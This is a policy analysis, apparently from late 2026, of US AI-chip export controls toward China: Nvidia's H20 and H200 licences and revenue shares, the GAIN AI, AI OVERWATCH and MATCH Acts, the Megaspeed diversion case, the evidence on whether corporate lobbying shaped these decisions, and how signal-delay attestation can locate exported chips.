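The arrangement never took a clear legal form. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia described the 15% as an "expectation" officials had expressed, and noted that the government had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to lawsuits.

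There were good grounds for a lawsuit. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. But the companies that would have paid had little reason to sue, since keeping 85% of the revenue was better than getting none. A competitor or a member of Congress would have struggled to show the direct injury that American courts require.

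The US government had little revenue to take a share of. Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences by 27 August, and its H20 sales in the quarter ending in October were only about $50 million. The government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million. By then the Chinese authorities had begun to discourage purchases.

### Should American buyers come first?

Some members of Congress wanted to limit sales to China by giving American customers priority. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. An exporter would have had to certify that the sale would not delay American orders and that it had no backlog of them.

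The bill split the technology industry. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and Amazon's cloud division told Senate staff that it did too. Both companies buy Nvidia's chips in huge quantities and would have been among the first customers served under the bill. Their support was no less self-interested than Nvidia's opposition, but it weakened Nvidia's claim to speak for American technology.

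The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill (NDAA), but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) attributes this to White House opposition, while the Bloomberg reporter Eastland attributes it to lobbying that Nvidia led and the White House backed. When Huang told senators a year later that the most powerful chips should go to American companies first, Banks replied that Nvidia had fought his bill to require that.

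### The H200 and the January rule

On 8 December 2025, within days of the decision to drop the GAIN AI Act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25% share. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 has a TPP of 15,840, almost seven times the H20's, and is fully capable of training large models. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

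Huang seems to have had unusual influence on this decision. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports, citing unnamed officials, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent months designing stricter controls and believed Trump agreed with them. Then Huang called Trump and recommended the sales, and the White House told officials to scrap the plans. Officials whose side lost may exaggerate the importance of one call. Trump also wanted good relations with President Xi, with whom he had agreed a trade truce in October.

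BIS's January 2026 rule turned the announcement into a policy of case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is far above it.

The exporter must also meet a series of conditions:

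- American customers must have enough of the chip, and the export must not delay their orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must name intended remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.
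- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States, although it may test a sample from each batch.

The first condition closely resembles the GAIN AI Act. The administration had helped keep a preference for American buyers out of the law, then adopted one itself five weeks later. Chipmakers had reason to prefer the administration's version because BIS can waive or rewrite a licensing condition without asking Congress, and it decides whether to believe the exporter's certificate.

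The rule also made it possible to collect the 25%. Case-by-case review is available only for chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia must bring the H200, which is made in Taiwan, to America for testing before sending it on to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, with an exemption for those that help build up the American technology industry. The government therefore collects its share as an import duty when the chips arrive, which is much safer legally than charging for an export licence. A court might still ask whether a duty aimed at goods on their way to China is really a tax on exports, but again the companies paying it would have little reason to bring the case.

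The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) defended the sales as good for "the American technology ecosystem". The bureau estimated in the January rule that the change would add about 100 licence applications a year.

Chinese buyers also suggested changes to the licence terms, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. By his account, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions early in 2026, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu. Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position on a call with American agencies. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that nobody has established whether the department accepted any of the changes. The department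 replied that it has long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, which is true, but officials less often hear foreign buyers' wishes in this way.

### What did BIS approve?

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the 2018 Act to publish records of applications to export AI chips to China. The records covered December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000, about 26%.

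The largest approvals that the press identified are below, as reported by Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and by Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Everything it requested |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | Half from Nvidia, half from AMD |
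| Didi | 99,780 | 24,780 from Nvidia, 75,000 from AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Out of about 950,000 requested |
| Baidu and BYD | 47,000 together | Everything they requested |
| All others | about 358,000 | |

If every approved chip was an H200, the approvals come to about 13.9 billion TPP, almost 18 times the basic three-year allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a country such as Poland or India. The government approved these sales to China within a year of abandoning the rule's limits on friendly countries, which were meant to keep chips from reaching China.

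Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when BIS approved its purchases, and the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD afterwards. The list does not prohibit exports, so the licences were lawful. But critics could easily use them to show that two parts of the government disagreed about the same companies.

The records do not show that BIS refused the other 2.5 million chips, since some applications may still have been under review in May. Approval only gave permission to sell, and the records marked the approved orders as not shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had been delivered by May. An Nvidia spokesperson said reviews had taken more than half a year, so American paperwork explains part of the delay.

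### Why did so few chips reach China?

Once BIS had approved the sales, the main obstacle was probably the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to rely less on American chips. It had begun to resist soon after Washington agreed to license the H20. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September officials reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering it. Customs officers then began inspecting Nvidia shipments at major ports, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

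Beijing treated the H200 similarly. In January 2026, as BIS was publishing its rule, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would approve imports only in special cases such as university research. Covington's lawyers warned, largely correctly, that Chinese regulators might block many of the sales that American regulators allowed. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had been shipped and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

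That summer, Chinese officials relaxed their position and told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. ByteDance and Tencent received some of the first deliveries. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Much of it was to remain in Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity for so many chips.

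CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company recorded $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026. In the quarter before, it recorded less than 1% of its data-centre revenue from such sales, which probably means under $1.1 billion. Together, those sales would come to less than $6,000 for each of the 600,000 chips. A server with eight H200s had cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market a year earlier, or more than $37,000 a chip. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the sales as revenue, or the two people's estimate may have been too high.

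Even in the better quarter, Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of H200s, about half of what it had earned from the much less powerful H20 in early 2025, before the government required a licence for it. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those that BIS had approved, and told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan, or about $900,000, roughly three times the price of a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no American licence, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If those orders go through, Nvidia will have earned far more in China from these cards than from the H200, which it lobbied hard to license.

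### Does keeping Nvidia out help Huawei?

The chipmakers' main argument for access is that the controls give Huawei a protected home market. They say Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's. Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips and lower its costs, while Chinese programmers get used to writing software for them. It can then compete with Nvidia in other countries, and Nvidia loses sales that would have paid for its own research. Huang repeated the argument to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

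The White House accepted much of this in 2025. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World* reports that officials approved H200 exports because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, and because they hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the aim as slowing China's drive for independence while withholding newer chips.

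Critics reply that computing power is what China's AI developers lack most, so selling it to them helps them immediately, regardless of how the sales later affect Huawei. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, called computing power America's main advantage and argued that China already had more electricity and engineers. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, predicted that Chinese cloud companies would use Nvidia's chips to run Chinese models and compete with American firms abroad. On this view, China could depend on Nvidia's chips and still lead in the products built on them.

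The events of 2026 favour the critics, though not decisively. The chipmakers' argument depends on Chinese companies choosing American chips if Washington lets them. Most apparently wanted to, but Beijing limited their choice. It allowed in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and reserved much of the remaining demand for domestic suppliers. Huawei therefore kept a protected market even though Washington had relaxed its controls, and China got some of the foreign chips it found hardest to replace.

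Nvidia could answer that Beijing became so protective because years of American controls had made Nvidia an unreliable supplier. This is probably partly true, since a buyer that has lost access to the A800, H800 and then the H20 has good reason to want a domestic alternative. But China had set out to replace foreign chips well before October 2022. A more open American policy might have slowed that effort without ending it.

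The performance of Huawei's chips is also in dispute. Huawei can link hundreds of weaker chips into a system that rivals Nvidia's, though it uses more electricity. But Chinese factories have struggled to make enough advanced chips and the memory they need. The tripling of H200 prices suggests that Chinese chips were not yet a full substitute in late 2026. While supply is this short, Huawei could probably sell everything it makes even if H200s were freely available, so keeping Nvidia out does little to increase Huawei's sales. The protected-market argument will be stronger if Huawei can make enough chips to meet demand.

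### How the Megaspeed case changed the politics

Many members of Congress had disliked the H200 decision from the start, but most Republicans said little about it in public. That changed in the autumn of 2026 because of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and American authorities had suspected it since 2024 of smuggling some of them to China. In late October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Huang, was working for China. The Chinese government denies this, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

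The Commerce Department's handling of its investigation bears directly on export policy. Lau and colleagues report that its agents worked on the case for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. According to the summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler gave him permission to speak to the enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" for them to share information. The department says it followed proper procedure, but Kessler was responsible for both Nvidia's licences and the agency investigating one of its largest customers. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List.

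The other is whether a chipmaker can track its products after selling them. On 1 December, after nearly twelve hours of closed-door questioning, Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. He maintained that the company had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Teter testified that Nvidia had decided in October 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed but might not have told its other customers in the region, some of which may have kept supplying Megaspeed.

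Diversion through Singapore is a different problem from licensed sales to Tencent or Alibaba, and evidence of diversion is of little use in judging whether those sales were wise. Supporters of the sales argue that smuggling proves only that controls leak, not that stricter ones would hold. But Nvidia had been the most effective opponent of new controls, and the affair damaged its credibility on all of them. Trump added to the anger by pressing Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who returned 11 days after resigning. The Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, which gave Republicans a reason to pass their own version of the controls before January.

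### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House, and Banks and Warren sponsored the Senate version. It would treat sales of advanced chips to countries such as China and Russia somewhat like weapons sales. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes the original procedure. A chipmaker would still apply to the Commerce Department, but the department would have to tell congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

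The bill would take less control of chip exports away from the president than its opponents, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, claimed in January 2026. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop one. The advance notice might matter more than the vote, because a president may avoid a sale that he would have to defend in public. If the procedure had existed in early 2026, Congress would have learned of Tencent's 150,000 chips before BIS approved them, instead of months later.

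The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 that January, and the Senate included a version in its defence bill in July. In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove or change the provisions, according to a Politico story summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They again argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development. The same approach had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

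By December the bill had become stricter. Eastland reports that it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier about drafts then in circulation, describe the ban as permanent. The bill would also restrict remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on remote access. These provisions would give a firmer legal basis to the kind of control BIS imposed in its November rule.

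The ban would have a limited effect on Nvidia's sales. Trump had already said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the bill would write his current policy into law. Because the ban would start at Blackwell, BIS could keep licensing the H200, which is one generation older.

### The MATCH Act and the servicing clause

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, a market where American toolmakers fear losing Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese competitors. The bill would first require American officials to negotiate with allied governments for matching controls. If the talks failed, the administration would have to apply American rules directly to the foreign companies. This would mainly affect ASML of the Netherlands, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

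An earlier version would also have stopped such companies from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already owned, including ASML's scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Scanners need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a servicing ban would have gradually reduced the output of existing factories, while a ban on new sales only limits their growth. Congress softened the clause in the final negotiations, so companies will be able to service the machines, but only with American permission.

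Eastland calls this a small win for the equipment makers, but it could turn out to be a large one. Its value depends on how licences are granted, which Congress has left to the executive branch, whose licensing decisions it set out to restrain. If officials were as generous as they were to SMIC's suppliers in 2020 and 2021, little of the original clause would remain, while a presumption of denial would come close to restoring the ban.

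### Where the bills stood in December 2026

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include both bills in the final NDAA, along with the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported chips. House and Senate leaders had already approved, so Scott was the last negotiator whose consent the bills needed. Within a day or two the White House had signalled that it would support some of the measures, though European leaders were urging Washington to drop the parts that affect Dutch and Japanese companies.

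By 5 December Congress had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at this stage in 2025. The new bills were in a stronger position because leaders of both parties had endorsed chip restrictions. If negotiators removed them, the Democrats could reintroduce the bills after taking control of Congress on 3 January, but they probably couldn't attach them to a bill that Trump would find as hard to veto.

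The length of the Blackwell ban would then matter, because an 18-month ban enacted in December 2026 would end in June 2028 unless Congress extended it. Trump would still have seven months in office and could again use licences to decide what China may buy.

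## How much of this was the work of lobbying?

Firms probably changed the outcome in a few of these disputes, most clearly when President Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In most of the others, officials had another reason to do what the firms wanted. Lobbying spending is not enough to establish how much influence firms had, because a company under threat spends more whether or not its efforts work.

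### What did the chipmakers spend?

Nvidia had almost no lobbying operation when BIS issued the first AI chip controls. CBS News reports in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* that the company's spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from four to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) spent $1.8 million in 2025, including $250,000 on outside firms. CBS also describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, helped run. Nvidia and the SIA together spent less than $7 million in 2025, so the $10.5 million may cover several years.

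Federal disclosures support the yearly totals. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, puts them at $4.97 million for Nvidia and $1.82 million for the SIA. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a higher 2025 figure for Nvidia, $6 million, from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog. A company's own report should already include its payments to outside lobbyists, so the watchdog may have counted some money twice by adding those lobbyists' reports.

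In its disclosure for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) names only five in-house lobbyists. Most of the rest of the 34 lobbyists probably work for outside firms. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, lists three such firms. Four of the five in-house lobbyists had held government jobs. One of them worked for Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, until October 2023, and lobbied for the SIA as recently as early 2025.

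Nvidia's lobbying spending was modest for a large technology company. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 alone, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Nvidia could easily afford to spend more, since what it spent on lobbying in the whole year was about a thousandth of the $4.5 billion it wrote off when the government blocked the H20.

The disclosures leave out much of what matters for export controls:

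- They give one total for every subject. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported $500,000 for the first quarter of 2025 across nine areas, including visas, taxes and chemical safety. The AI Diffusion Rule takes up one phrase.
- They can be out of date. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 still lists the AI Diffusion Rule as a "proposed regulation", although BIS had published it in January and abandoned it in May.
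- Nvidia does not disclose how much of its payments to trade associations goes to lobbying, as the shareholder group ICCR complains.
- Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code, which covers contacts with fewer officials than the lobbying law's own definition. Calls to the head of BIS may therefore not count.
- The lobbying law exempts contacts about filings that an agency must keep confidential. Applications for export licences probably qualify, and licences are how chipmakers won most of their access to China.

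### Did the spending come before the decisions?

If Nvidia's spending caused the decisions it wanted, the company should have spent most of the money before those decisions were made. The table compares the spending with the decisions. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the $3.46 million that ICCR gives for the first nine months.

| Period | Nvidia's reported spending | Decisions on AI chips |
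|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $90,000 | BIS issues the first controls |
| 2024 | $640,000 | BIS restricts memory chips |
| January–June 2025 | $1.6 million | BIS blocks the H20, then drops the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million | Officials promise H20 licences |
| October–December 2025 | $1.5 million | Congress drops the GAIN AI Act; Trump approves H200 sales |
| January–March 2026 | $1.3 million | BIS begins case-by-case review of the H200 |
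| July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | The Senate adds the AI OVERWATCH Act to its defence bill |

More than two-thirds of the 2025 money came after June, too late to affect the AI Diffusion Rule. Little of it could have influenced the promise of H20 licences either, which Nvidia announced in mid-July. The timing fits the two decisions of December 2025 better, but Nvidia's highest quarterly spending came in 2026, when it was losing ground in Congress. Nvidia also gained some of its political tools only after its main victories. In August 2026 it set up a committee through which employees can donate to candidates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. The same report says Nvidia had hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official, to run its external affairs.

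Nvidia's opponents had money too. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the GAIN AI Act, together spent $6.4 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, more than three times as much as Nvidia. They lost, but they were lobbying on many other subjects and may have put little effort into this bill. A year later, Anthropic, which had defended the AI Diffusion Rule, spent $2.11 million in a quarter, almost the same as Nvidia, and listed the AI OVERWATCH Act among the subjects of its lobbying. For chip exports, a campaigner was clearly wrong to tell Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

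### What does research on lobbying find?

Political scientists have generally found that money does not reliably predict who wins. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on and followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Those defending existing policy had the main advantage.

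That finding helps explain how Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act, since it only had to keep a new law from passing. It explains less about the H200, where Nvidia needed a policy change and got one. Existing policy has an advantage largely because many people must agree to change it. Changing an ordinary law requires both chambers of Congress and the president, but changing a BIS licensing policy can require only the president and a few officials. Lobbying a president who is willing to listen may therefore work better on export controls than on most of the 98 issues.

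*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared the requests in almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 agency rules, issued between 1994 and 2001, with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final versions. Agencies tended to move in the direction businesses wanted but not in the direction other groups wanted, and the effect was larger when businesses sent a larger share of the comments. The dispute over hacking tools followed this pattern, but most of the other controls could not, because BIS issued them without a proposal.

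In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied a less public stage, White House review. Using data on more than 1,500 rules, they found that a rule was more likely to change during this review if groups had lobbied the reviewers about it, especially when those groups wanted the same thing. The study was possible because the review office publishes a log of its meetings, but that log doesn't include an executive's phone call to the Commerce Secretary.

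Research of this kind on export controls is scarce, probably because BIS seldom takes comments in advance and must keep licence applications confidential. The closest comparison is with tariffs. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak and colleagues examined about 7,000 requests from listed companies for exemption from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had given more to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given more to Democrats were less likely. This is better evidence of influence than a change of policy after a protest, because officials judged similar requests under the same published criteria. But the study concerns imports and political donations, so it shows only that such favouritism is possible in trade decisions.

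### What do the controls cost exporters?

The best evidence that exporters' complaints have a real basis is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024). The study covers American companies that supplied Chinese customers targeted by new export controls. After a control was announced, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank loans also declined. They tended to cut ties with other Chinese customers as well as the targeted ones, and they did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

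These figures measure costs to suppliers and their shareholders, and a control could still be worth those costs if it protects national security. Some of the fall in share prices may reflect fear of further controls or of Chinese retaliation. Still, the losses are far larger than any lobbying budget. A company facing the average loss could justify spending $5 million on lobbying that raised its chance of avoiding the loss by 0.6 percentage points. Companies therefore have good reason to lobby even when they expect to fail, so high spending is weak evidence that lobbying works.

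### What else could explain the changes?

Nearly every change that firms wanted had at least one plausible cause besides lobbying. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the evidence about each dispute.

| Change | Main rival explanation | Likely importance of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Freer encryption exports, 2000 | Source code was spreading over the internet | Large, through Congress |
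| Higher computer limit, 2002 | Ordinary computers were getting faster | Moderate, mainly over timing |
| End of the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | The new president wanted to negotiate chip deals himself | Moderate |
| H20 licences, 2025 | Talks with China over rare-earth magnets | Moderate |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule, 2025 | Trade truce with China | Small |
| H200 sales, 2025 | Trade truce, and the belief that Huawei's systems were comparable | Large |

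The new president's existing views explain the end of the AI Diffusion Rule fairly well, but they cannot explain why the same administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and then promised in July to license it. Nvidia's appeals and the talks with China are both plausible reasons for the reversal.

Foreign governments often wanted the same thing as the firms, which makes it hard to tell whose pressure influenced policy. For example, Polish ministers and Microsoft both objected to the limits on chip exports to Poland. The clearest sign of foreign influence comes from 2000, when the American government matched the European Union's new encryption terms within weeks, as it had promised.

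Obsolescence was a strong argument for raising the 1990s computer limits but a weaker one for releasing the H200. By December 2025 Nvidia was making very few H200s because it was concentrating on newer chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). But people familiar with the Chinese companies' plans said no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training AI models.

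### The Affiliates Rule as a test

The Affiliates Rule is an unusually good case for telling lobbying and trade bargaining apart. BIS issued it in late September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule covers companies that are at least 50% owned by listed companies, counting the stakes of different listed owners together. *BIS's 50% Rule*, in The National Law Review, gives the example of a company that would be covered because one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

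Exporters had good reason to dislike this. Previously they could check a customer's name against a government list, but now they would also have to investigate who owned the customer. If they knew that a listed company held a share but not how large it was, they would have to find out or apply for a licence. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, a customer with more than one listed owner would be subject to the strictest terms that applied to any of them, even if that owner held a smaller stake than another.

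Within six weeks BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in South Korea on 30 October. Under the truce, China also suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The rule's suspension began on 10 November and was due to last a year. On 24 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, and BIS later extended the suspension to the same date.

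If pressure from exporters had driven the suspension, BIS would probably have changed the parts of the rule that exporters found hardest to follow. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn the rule nor revised its substance. BIS also said it had not considered the public comments when it extended the suspension and would leave them for later rulemaking. Exporters could have influenced the decision privately, but bargaining with China is enough to explain both the dates and the unchanged text.

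The suspension also helped exporters less than a real victory would have. As of early December 2026, the rule is due to return when the suspension ends in January unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that exporters must still investigate doubtful ownership and keep records during the suspension. Exporters must therefore prepare for the rule's return, which depends on negotiations they are not part of.

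### How much did direct access matter?

Nvidia had exceptional access to senior officials. Three people told CBS that Teter was in regular contact with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and two of them said he sometimes called several times a day. A former Commerce official said people inside the department believed these efforts had led the department to put Nvidia's success ahead of national security. Nvidia responded that Teter is forthright and engages respectfully on issues critical to the company.

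CBS does not name the former officials, who were sharply critical of Teter. One described Teter berating a senior official who had asked about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips. That meeting took place under President Biden, whose administration kept tightening the controls, so Teter's forcefulness alone doesn't explain Nvidia's later success. The officials who took over in 2025 were more willing to listen.

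CBS also quotes a former SIA official who said that Nvidia would not let the association acknowledge any national security concerns. This may have been true of some statements, but the SIA opened its April 2025 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule by accepting that export controls are an important security tool. Nvidia probably had less control over the group than the official described.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had even better access than Teter. According to the Revolving Door Project, he paid $1 million to dine with President Trump at Mar-a-Lago, travelled with him to the Middle East and Britain, and joined his council of science advisers. Access gave Huang a chance to argue his case, but it did not guarantee the result. Press reports placed the dinner in early April 2025, only days before the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20.

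Huang's reported call to Trump about the H200 is the best evidence that access changed a decision, because officials had been preparing stricter controls until then. Eastland and Ford attribute the H200 decision partly to Huang's intense lobbying, but they describe the chipmakers' wider campaign to sell AI hardware freely to China as unsuccessful.

The consultation of Chinese buyers over the H200's licence terms is harder to interpret. According to the congressional summary of Teter's testimony, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Kessler asked Teter to pass the buyers' views to American agencies. BIS therefore sought those views through Nvidia, and the company did not have to push for access. Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie* reports that the Commerce Department maintains the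 process produced complete and rigorous conditions that protected national security.

An agency may need to ask buyers whether they can meet a condition, such as a requirement to screen remote users. But those buyers also benefit from conditions that are easy to meet, so the effect of consulting them depends on which of their edits, if any, the department accepted. The consultation was fairly harmless if the department only corrected technical errors. If their edits led it to remove a check on who could use the chips, foreign customers helped weaken a control meant to restrain them.

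### What would prove influence?

Lobbying influenced a decision only if officials would have decided differently without it. When a firm protests and the government then changes a rule, the firm may have persuaded officials, or it may have asked for a change they already intended to make. The two cases look the same from outside, and firms and their critics each have reasons to exaggerate the firm's role.

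Documents could settle some of the cases. For the H200 terms, investigators would need the draft that Kessler sent to Teter, the edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and the conditions in the final licences. If officials accepted an edit they had previously opposed, that would be strong evidence of influence. For the H200 decision itself, investigators would need the plans that existed before Huang's call and any record of why the White House abandoned them.

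Comparing similar applications would also help. By May 2026, for example, BIS had approved all the chips Tencent requested but only about 8% of those Alibaba requested. Nvidia's access to officials cannot easily explain that gap, because Nvidia wanted to sell to both companies. The gap may reflect the size of the requests, officials' different views of the two buyers, or applications still under review. With dates and reasons for each decision, researchers could check whether applications did better after a company contacted senior officials.

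The Affiliates Rule will offer another test on 10 January 2027. Bargaining with China will look like an even stronger explanation if the truce and the rule's suspension end together or both continue, and a weaker one if the truce continues but BIS lets the rule return. If the truce ends but BIS keeps the rule suspended, pressure from exporters will look more important than it does now.

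## Which compute-governance proposals have firms resisted, and what would make them last?

Compute governance uses control over AI chips and data centres to oversee or limit AI development. Its supporters focus on chips because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy software. Firms have mainly resisted proposals to track exported chips, to check the identity of customers who rent computing power, and to set legal limits at a fixed amount of computation. Tracking has advanced furthest. By December 2026 Nvidia required it of some customers, and Congress was close to requiring it.

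### How signal delay locates a chip

Modern AI chips hold a secret key with which they can prove their identity, a process called attestation. To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time for the round trip gives a maximum distance:

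maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an exporter has sent a chip to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If the reply arrives in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres. The chip could then be in Hainan, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection, so a slow reply does not prove smuggling.

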